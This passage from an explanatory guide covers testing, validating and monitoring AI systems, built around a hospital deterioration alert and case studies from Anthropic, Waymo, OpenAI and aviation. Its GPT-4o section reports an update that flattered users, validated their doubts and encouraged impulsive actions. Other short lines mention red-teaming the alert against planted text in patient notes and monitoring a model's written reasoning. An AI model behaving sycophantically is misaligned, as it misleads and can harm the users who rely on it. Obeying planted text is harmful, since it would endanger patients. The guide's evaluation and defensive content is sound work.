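These calculations assume that every deterioration still appears in the records, but a useful alert helps prevent some of them. Suppose nurses respond to the 17 correct alerts and prevent 10 of the deteriorations. The records then show only 10 deteriorations a week, of which the alert flagged 7. Its recall appears to be about 72% and only 11% of its alerts appear correct, although the model is working exactly as before. The outcome check would probably raise an alarm even though the alert was preventing harm.

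Retraining on these records could make things worse. The new model would learn that patients with certain warning signs usually recover, but not that they recovered because nurses came.

The hospitals can avoid part of this problem by counting patients who deteriorated without an alert. Nurses received no warning about these patients, so the alert cannot have kept them out of the count by helping to prevent their deterioration. The expected count over four weeks is about 11 at 86% recall and 24 at 70%, and the upper three-sigma limit would be 21. However, the count also rises when the wards admit sicker patients.

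Another option is to count urgent treatment as an outcome alongside deterioration. This includes the patients whom nurses rescued, but also those treated only because of a false alert. Clinicians can instead review a random sample of patients without seeing the scores, which is slower but harder to distort.

Withholding some alerts at random would give the clearest evidence. Once there is good reason to think that alerts save lives, few hospitals could defend doing this for high-risk patients. Hospitals might be able to defend it for patients close to the alert threshold, for whom the benefit of a check is uncertain.

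### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why the company was slow to find them.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers unintentionally made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

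Anthropic introduced the other two bugs in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

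The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first bug was also hard to detect because it misrouted so few requests. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a 90% success rate would have fallen by only 0.7 percentage points. Detecting that drop with the same power and false-alarm rate as the hospitals' outcome check would take about 11,000 test cases, and no number of cases would have revealed the bug if they all ran on correctly configured servers.

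The average also understated the harm to some users, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Comparing results between groups of servers would have been more sensitive than tracking a single average. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

Complaints are useful, but they are a biased sample. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A sudden rise in complaints is usually more informative than their total, especially if the system automatically records the time and software version with each one.

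### Privacy

Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed its investigation by limiting when engineers could read conversations, particularly those that users had not reported. As a result, engineers could not easily examine the failures they needed to reproduce.

The hospitals face the same conflict, since investigating a missed patient may require reading that patient's notes. Removing names doesn't solve this. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details in an incident report can identify someone. For example, a ward may have only one 84-year-old who collapsed on a Tuesday night. Copying notes into a monitoring log also gives attackers another place to steal them from.

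Most routine monitoring needs only counts, such as the number of alerts or the share of missing readings. The hospitals can keep the notes in the records system, let named investigators open them for a stated reason, and log who looked at what. They should settle these rules before launch, because negotiating access after an incident adds to the delay.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Incident reports can reveal failures that a company's own tests did not. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes manufacturers' accounts of such defects, including Waymo's in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

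Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. In mid-September, it widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases, and a safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case, and filed the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

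Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

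The count alone doesn't show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the corrected software for much longer, so the fixed cars could have more incidents in total even at a lower rate. To compare the rates, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars encountered stopped school buses in each period.

The January case in Austin also had a different immediate cause, the remote assistant's wrong answer. A monitor that looked only for the original software fault would have missed it. It is better to count every illegal pass and then sort the cases by cause. Cameras on Austin's school buses film passing cars, which gave investigators evidence that did not depend on Waymo.

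Few AI systems have such good outside witnesses. Rao and colleagues report that incident databases use different criteria, that organisations have little incentive to report, and that monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Some of their participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The hospitals should define in advance what counts as an incident, and include near misses, such as a patient a nurse happened to find in time.

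### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo also publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. The latest figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026:

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
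| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights those figures by where its cars drive, since some parts of a city are more dangerous than others.

People don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

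The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. It implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because chance can greatly affect so small a count, the true average could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which means a reduction of about 85% to 99%. Waymo also doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

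Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports its study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. They also had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. That difference varied by city, from 76% fewer such crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

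The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and they often travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Empty trips probably explain only part of the difference in Waymo's figures, because airbag deployments, which should depend less on the number of passengers, are also 82% lower. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

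The comparison group also includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with only sober, attentive drivers. The existing comparison is still the right one for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, and there is strong evidence that it would on these roads.

But the crash figures don't reflect the school-bus problem, because none of those incidents caused a crash. They also average over many versions of the software, so they could look excellent for months after a bad update. And they don't apply to freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into active construction zones.

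The safety of other companies' vehicles is harder to monitor. These companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Even for Waymo, the IIHS researchers had to read and classify crash reports by hand, and IIHS warns that the current data system could not support continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet.

### Thresholds, owners and actions

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that a system's operators should detect harm quickly enough for a named owner to act before it exceeds a set tolerance. Nobody has yet tested whether the full method improves decisions, but this part of it is hard to dispute. The hospitals' alarms might look like this:

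| Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of a ward's readings missing for an hour | Supplier's chief engineer | Block scores that lack key readings, and ask nurses to check those patients |
| A result fails to reach the right chart | Head of clinical records | Correct the chart at once, and pause the alert if the cause is unclear |
| Fewer than 42 or more than 90 alerts in a week | Supplier's chief engineer | Check the data feeds and recent updates within a day |
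| Nine or more of the last 36 deteriorating patients missed | Chief nurse | Add extra rounds and review the missed cases |
| Vital signs alone give a much higher score than the full model | Head of information security | Send a nurse, then check the notes for planted text |

The 10% threshold comes from the robustness test, in which the original alert worked with 10% of readings missing but not with 20%. The hospitals would need to repeat that test on the retrained model. The last alarm will often be false, because a reassuring note can have a good medical explanation. A team could also monitor the reasoning that some language models write out before answering.

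The retrained alert already produces about 49 false alarms a week, which risks the kind of alarm fatigue that led doctors to ignore Epic's first sepsis model. The retrained model finds 86% of deteriorating patients. If nurses answer 95% of its alerts, about 82% of deteriorating patients get help. If they answer only 75%, about 65% do. That drop is larger than the one the fall to 70% recall would cause if nurses kept answering 95%, so the hospitals should track response rates as closely as the model's accuracy.

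Operators can reduce the load of alarms by sending urgent messages only when someone needs to act within minutes, and collecting the rest for a weekly review. They can also combine alarms that have the same cause, since one broken network switch might otherwise trigger forty. If nobody has acted on a particular alarm for several months, its threshold is probably wrong or its purpose unclear.

An operator can act before a full repair is ready. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a software fix, according to NHTSA's recall notice. It responded similarly to a later construction-zone problem by restricting freeway driving, according to another NHTSA notice. A hospital could likewise turn off the alert in one type of ward and keep it running in the others.

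The hospitals should also test the monitoring itself. An engineer could disconnect the notes from a test copy of the system on a Sunday night, without warning the people on duty, and time how long the right person takes to act.

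## Combining the activities across a project

If monitoring raises an alarm, the hospital may have to repeat testing, verification or validation that it thought was finished. If the supplier retrains the model, someone has to decide which tests to repeat, who will check the new results, and whether the wards can keep using the old version until then. These decisions are easier if the team put all four activities on one schedule before it built or bought anything.

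### From design to retirement

A schedule for the alert might look like this:

| Stage | Main activity | Evidence | Who checks it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Validating the requirements | Hazard list, R1 to R4, clinicians' review of the inputs | Clinicians who did not write the requirements | Whether to go ahead |
| Data | Testing and verifying the data | Source of each batch, re-marked sample of outcomes | A data specialist outside the training team | Whether to train on these records |
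| Training | Testing the model | Scores on development data, first robustness curve | Supplier's test team | Which candidate to keep |
| Integration | Testing and verifying the whole system | Results for R1 to R4 | The four requirement owners and an outside tester | Whether to connect it to live data |
| Pilot | Validation | Silent run, then supervised use | Ward staff and a clinician from outside the project | Whether to release, change or stop |
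| Release | Verifying the installed version | Proof that it is the version tested, rollback drill, list of open doubts | Hospital's medical director | Which wards get it, and with what limits |
| Operation | Monitoring | Control charts, missed cases, complaints | The owner of each alarm | Whether to continue, restrict or retrain |
| Retirement | Verification and monitoring | Closed accounts, archived records, audit of nurses' rounds | Heads of clinical records and information security | When to switch it off |

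The work in the early rows produces more evidence than teams tend to expect. In the British government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the planning phase should produce a risk register and target values for later tests. During training, the framework treats 99% accuracy on the training data but 85% on the validation data as a warning that the model is memorising its examples.

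The framework's seven phases end with monitoring, but retirement should have its own row because staff may have come to depend on the system. If nurses' rounds had weakened as much as in the earlier example of over-reliance, switching off the alert might leave about 80% of deteriorating patients without timely help, compared with 30% before the hospital bought it. The hospital should therefore rebuild the rounds before switching the alert off.

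### The V and the W

Systems engineers often draw a project as a V. The left arm runs down from the users' needs to the system's requirements, the design of each part and the code. The right arm runs up as engineers test each part, then the parts together, then the whole system against its requirements, and finally whether the system suits its users. Each step on the right checks the step at the same height on the left. This approach works well for the software that carries a score to a patient's chart, because an engineer writes that software from a design.

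It works less well for the model, whose behaviour comes from data rather than requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to this shift. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, proposed a W-shaped process instead. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps.

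The W starts with the requirements for the learned component. On the first way down, the team prepares the data, chooses metrics and candidate designs, and trains the model. At the middle peak, it evaluates the single chosen model on test data not used in training or selection. On the second way down, engineers convert the model to run on the hardware it will use in service. On the final way up, they check the converted model, check independently that the team used the data properly, and verify the original requirements.

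The V has no equivalent of the second descent, and teams working with learned models can easily skip it. Suppose the supplier rounds the alert's weights to fit the model on the hospital's server. The rounded model may give slightly different scores, so the laboratory results for R1 may not hold. A proof of R3 for the original weights doesn't cover the rounded ones.

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA uses the W for the learned component alongside a V for everything else, and expects teams to repeat parts of the W many times. It also asks them to watch for "derived" requirements, which first appear during the work on data or training. For example, the supplier might discard every training record with a missing temperature. The live alert would then need a new rule for patients without a temperature reading, and the people responsible for the hazard list would need to know about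 it.

Validation changes least. EASA leaves the validation of requirements to traditional methods, in which experts review whether the operating conditions are correct and complete. An expert who checked that the alert's operating conditions covered patients' ages and types of monitor, but overlooked how often patients deteriorate, would have missed the problem on the planned-surgery ward.

The W-shaped process is still guidance. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning and of systems that operate without anyone present. A separate EASA proposal would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

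### The alert's second round

Suppose that in the first round the hospital chose a design in which a small network handles the readings, so that a verifier could prove R3. The alert also met R1, R2 and R4 on the original wards.

Validation then failed on the planned-surgery ward, where only 15% of alerts were correct, below the 20% that R1 requires. The supplier retrained the model and halved the share of patients wrongly flagged.

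Because retraining changed the weights, the old results for the model no longer count. The team decides to repeat the following:

| | What the team repeats | Why |
|---|---|---|
| R1, performance | The full test, on about 10,000 planned-surgery records | New weights and different patients |
| R2, reliability | 2,995 records, but only through the new ward's gateway | The rest of the software is unchanged |
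| R3, robustness | The full proof | The old proof covers only the old weights |
| R4, security | All 299 attempts, and a new adaptive campaign | The new model may obey text that the old one ignored |

R1 takes the longest. The ward would need 20 months to supply 10,000 records, and none of them can come from patients whose records the supplier used for retraining. A group of hospitals that together admit 1,000 such patients a week could collect them in ten weeks. If the retrained alert again finds 172 of 200 and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800, 26% of its alerts are correct. The lower confidence bound is 22.8%, so the alert passes.

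That result covers only planned surgery. If the hospital also wants to use the new model on its original wards, it has to repeat R1 there, which takes another 4,000 records. Otherwise it can keep the old model on those wards and maintain two versions.

For R2, the team has to show that the rest of the software is unchanged. An engineer can compare the installed files with the tested ones and confirm that the new model writes its scores in the same format. The engineer should also measure how long the new model takes to run, because a slower model could cause the chart software to time out and lose the result. The ward's recovery room sends its readings through a separate gateway that was not tested in the first round, so that route needs its own 2,995 clean records.

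Before repeating R4 on the new model, the red team needs to write a new threat model, because staff on this ward paste patients' questionnaires into the notes.

Some evidence remains valid after the language model is retrained. The proof that planted text cannot suppress an alert based on vital signs alone does not depend on any assumptions about the model, so it also holds for the retrained one. Such proofs are especially valuable when the supplier retrains the model often.

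After these tests, the retrained alert still needs a silent run and a supervised pilot on the ward.

### What starts another round

Most alarms need a repair or a closer look, and the hospital should decide in advance which ones lead to retesting. If the alert misses nine or more of the last 36 deteriorating patients, clinicians review the cases first, because chance alone will sometimes produce that result. If they conclude that recall has really fallen, the hospital retests R1 and probably retrains the model. New monitors with a larger measurement error would require a new proof of R3 even if every chart looked normal.

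The rate of deterioration also needs a lower limit, because with its current error rates the retrained alert fails R1 on any ward where fewer than about 1.4% of patients deteriorate. A surgical ward could fall below that rate just by improving its care.

### Incidents and failed validations

When the alert misses a patient, the hospital should save the exact inputs, reproduce the miss on the same software version and look for the cause. Engineers can then turn the case into a permanent test and add variations. For example, if a slipped sensor hid a falling oxygen level, they could test the same fault at other times and with other sensors. Every later version has to pass these tests before release.

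These cases should stay out of the random sample for R1. Suppose the hospital added 20 missed patients to its original 200. The alert would find 172 of 220, or 78%, and would seem to have got worse. If the supplier then trained the model on those 20 until the alert caught them all, it would find 192 of 220, or 87%, but might be no better on new patients.

A failed validation can show that the requirement needs rewriting. R1 applies to "adults on general wards, in their usual mix", which is too vague now that the hospital knows how much precision depends on the mix. The new version should name the types of ward and the lowest rate of deterioration it covers.

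The hospital could also have lowered R1's 20% limit to 15% when the alert failed. Nurses would then make nearly six needless checks for each correct alert, instead of the four that R1 allows. That could be reasonable if the surgical nurses have time. But the chief nurse should be able to defend the new limit without mentioning the test result, and the file should still record the old limit and the failure.

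### Independent checkers

People tend to miss faults in their own work, partly because they repeat the assumptions that caused those faults. A second reviewer helps only by catching faults the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss one fault in five. If their misses are independent, only one fault in 25 gets past both, but if the second reviewer just reads the first one's report, one in five may still get past.

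A different job title is therefore not enough to make a checker independent. The person who checks R1 should draw a separate sample of patients, and the clinicians who decide which patients deteriorated should not see the alert's scores. The supplier's chief engineer is responsible for R3, so someone else should run the verifier. Outside assessors are less likely to have a stake in the launch date, but they know the system less well and depend on the supplier for access. The British framework suggests that external auditors may need to examine the highest-risk systems before deployment.

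Independent checking can also save work. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) proposed that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if its output is fully and independently verified, as when a separate program checks an AI-written proof. If staff rely on the tool without such a check, EASA would have it qualified to a level that matches the risk.

EASA's concept paper would also allow some overlap between the training and test sets for less critical uses. This seems a poor way to save effort, since overlap inflates the score by an amount that is hard to estimate. A smaller test on separate data would at least have a known margin of error.

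### The GPT-4o release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it was too agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups of users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy,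 even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company relied on the measurements and released the new version despite the testers' doubts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

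The two favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The evaluations didn't measure the fault, so good scores couldn't show that it was absent. The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training signal. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that uses the same kind of rating. Only the testers judged the model by a different standard.

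OpenAI also thinks that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial by itself. Testing them separately therefore couldn't replace a thorough test of the final version.

OpenAI says the launch was "the wrong call", but it doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they nearly always do, blocking every release that testers doubt would stop nearly every good update. A better rule is to test the doubts. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what bothered them, written fifty similar prompts, and had people compare the old and new answers without knowing which was which. That would have delayed the launch by perhaps a few days.

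The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on expert judgement, even when A/B results look good. The hospital could adopt a similar rule. If a nurse in the pilot says that the alerts "always seem to come late", the medical director should have the timing measured before release or record why the release is going ahead without that measurement.

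### Dividing the budget

No hospital has the resources to run every test on every version. CDDO describes the British framework as a set of modules that teams choose from according to the type of system and its risk. EASA similarly wants the effort to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

The best use of the next day of work depends on both the size of each risk and how well it has already been tested. For the alert, doubling the R1 sample from 200 to 400 deteriorating patients would raise the lower bound on recall from 80.5% to 82.3%, if recall stayed at 86%. Observing how nurses respond could be far more useful, because unanswered alerts in the earlier example cut the share of deteriorating patients who got help by 17 percentage points.

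The order of the work matters too. Suppose a two-day review of the inputs has a one in five chance of stopping a bad design that would otherwise go through 40 days of testing. Doing the review first takes two days and saves an average of eight days of testing. The hospital should also reserve money for later rounds. It can save money by asking the supplier to combine several small updates into one release, although a fault in a combined release is harder to trace to its cause.

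### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers most of this schedule for the systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks, run a quality system, keep technical documentation, assess the system's conformity with the Act, and monitor it after sale. But the main duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the supporting technical standards and national bodies were late. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the change took effect on 27 July and left the underlying obligations in place.

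High-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. The hospital alert would probably fall in the second group, because medical devices did not get the exemption that machinery did. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) criticises this difference in treatment.

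The later date could still effectively change. A separate proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament planned to vote on the revision of that law in December.

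Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling copies of them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption protects hospitals from suddenly losing a working system, but it also gives suppliers a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged when patients would be better off with a new one.

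The amendments directly affect testing and monitoring. Suppliers of AI in regulated products may now test it in real conditions before approval, subject to safeguards and to the law on each product. The European Commission can no longer impose a standard template for monitoring plans, so suppliers can fit the plan to their own system. That flexibility is useful but will make plans harder to compare.

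The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles change differently, by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The guidance, first issued in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, applies to all three of the FDA's main routes to market.

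A supplier could have used such a plan for the planned-surgery ward. The plan might allow retraining on records from new types of ward, provided the new model passes R1 on 200 deteriorating patients whose records were not used to develop it, and R3 and R4 hold again. The supplier would have to set the pass rule in advance. But if the plan mentioned only retraining, it would not cover the patients' questionnaires, because they are a new kind of input.

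## Judging whether the evidence is enough

The hospital's medical director has to decide whether to release the retrained alert on the planned-surgery ward. The director will have many test results, proofs and charts to consider, most of them from people who want the release to go ahead. An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

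*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators were starting to set goals instead of detailed rules, and operators had to show how they met those goals. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted safety cases after their own disasters.

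### An assurance case for R1

An assurance case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and an argument that connects them. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates what was measured from what the measurement means. For example, the measurement "The alert found 172 of 200 recorded deteriorations" supports the useful claim "The alert will find at least 80% of future deteriorations" only under certain assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby write these assumptions next to the step that needs them, because the assumptions are often the main source of doubt.

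A defeater is a doubt that would break the argument if it were true. Examples in *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) include unreliable evidence, gaps in reasoning and overly strict claims. The team has to answer each defeater, or accept it openly and explain why the remaining risk is negligible.

A short case for R1 could claim that, on planned-surgery wards, the retrained alert finds at least 80% of patients who deteriorate and at least 20% of its alerts are correct. The claim depends on five links, and all of them have to hold. The details are invented:

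| Link | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The alert passed the test | 172 of 200 patients found (lower bound 80.5%), and 26% of alerts correct (lower bound 22.8%) | The supplier ran earlier tests and left out the failures |
| The test used only what was known at the time | Engineers replayed each record as it stood | Nurses backdated some notes |
| The recorded outcomes are right | Clinicians reviewed charts without seeing the scores | Nobody recorded some of the deteriorations |
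| The test patients resemble this ward's future patients | 10,000 records from a group of hospitals | Other hospitals supplied most of the records |
| The ward runs the tested version | An engineer compared the files | Someone changed a setting afterwards |

The recorded outcomes are the weakest part of the evidence. The test included 9,310 patients who had no alert and were recorded as stable. If just two of them had actually deteriorated, the alert would have found 172 of 202, its lower bound would be 79.6%, and it would fail R1. Re-marking a random sample of charts can't rule this out. Even if clinicians re-marked 500 charts and found no errors, there could still be more than 50 errors among the 9,310.

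The hospital could instead search all 9,310 records for deaths, cardiac arrests and emergency transfers, which a computer can do quickly. It could also run a larger test. If the alert found 361 of 420 patients, reversing the result would require 11 unrecorded deteriorations, but collecting the records would take 21 weeks instead of ten.

There is also little evidence about this ward. At 500 patients a month, the ward would have supplied about 1,150 of the records, with about 23 deteriorations. If the alert found 20 of those, the lower bound for this ward alone would be 68%. The claim therefore depends on the other hospitals' patients being similar to this ward's, but Epic's newer sepsis model behaved very differently at different hospitals.

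### How evidence adds up

Several safeguards are better than one only if they don't all fail on the same cases. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is 0 if each safeguard always works when the other fails, and 10% if the same cases defeat both. In general, if the safeguards fail at rates $r$ and $s$, the rate $j$ at which both fail satisfies

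$$j\le r,\qquad j\le s,\qquad j\ge 0,\qquad j\ge r+s-1.$$

These limits are called Fréchet bounds. On the ward, the alert misses 14% of deteriorating patients and nurses' rounds miss 30%. If the misses are independent, 4% of these patients get no timely help, but the figure could be as high as 14%. It may well be closer to 14%, because patients with few symptoms and short notes are hard for both the model and nurses to spot. The hospital can check this by looking up the 28 patients the alert missed in the test. If nurses reached only 14 of them in time, the two safeguards together miss 7%.

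Evidence for a claim combines in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine that testing alone would make an assessor 95% confident of a claim and code analysis alone would make them 90% confident. If the two methods have independent weaknesses, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. The assumption of independence matters more when the evidence is weaker. Two sources that each give 49% confidence could together justify anything from 49% to 98%.

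Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the overall confidence by the assessor's confidence that the methods are independent. If the assessor is 90% confident of this, the overall confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. This seems too harsh, because the tests alone would justify 95% even if the analysis added nothing.

When every link in a chain must hold, doubts accumulate instead. If the director is 95% sure of each of the five links for R1, confidence in the whole claim is 77% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this calculation for whole assurance cases, because it gives very low confidence in any large case, but it suits a short chain like this.

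Some researchers object to such numbers because they suggest a precision that nobody has. Bloomfield and Rushby describe failures involving both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about how the seals would perform in the cold. The 77% is only a rough guide, but it shows that five fairly solid links can still leave a lot of doubt.

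### Combining earlier confidence with a clean run

Before the hospital counts clean records for R2, it has some reasons for confidence, such as proofs about the code and the supplier's track record on similar software. Bayesian statistics can combine these with test results, but the usual methods require a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Nobody can justify a prior in such detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the choice of prior can determine the conclusion.

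Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that this prior puts all its weight on just two failure rates. Let $\theta$ be the earlier confidence that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the limit the system has to meet. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence that it meets the limit is at least

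$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

R2's limit is 1 in 1,000. If the hospital starts out 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, it needs 1,731 clean records to become 95% confident that the rate is within R2's limit, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure bound. If it starts out 50% confident, it needs 3,270. The two methods aren't strictly comparable, because this 95% is a degree of belief about the software, while the zero-failure bound's 95% is how often the testing method gives a correct bound.

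The method is very sensitive to failures. Suppose the hospital also believes that no such software could do better than one failure in a million records. A single failure in the 1,731 records would then cut the hospital's confidence to about 2%. Under what is now the least favourable prior, good software is almost perfect, so any failure would suggest that this software is bad.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a simpler calculation for critical systems. If the only evidence is that a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, it has only even odds of lasting another $n$. If there are also good grounds for 95% confidence that the system contains no faults, it will probably run for another $10n$ hours without failing. Most of this assurance comes from the 95% confidence, because a system without faults never fails.

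The earlier confidence therefore needs strong support. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking how many similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The hospital might have such a record for the software that sends scores to the charts, but it has none for the learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider it infeasible at present to understand learned models sufficiently.

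The same reasoning supports releasing a system in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that must eventually run for a billion hours without a critical failure, but only 100,000 in its first year. That first year requires 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, and each failure-free year then provides evidence for the next. Early users bear more of the risk, and any major update weakens the evidence. A hospital could start with one ward and add others as failure-free hours accumulate.

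### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire-suppression system. The aircraft had been declared safe in a safety case finished the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

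*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains how this happened. The manufacturer wrote the whole case. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft took part, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked a proper solution.

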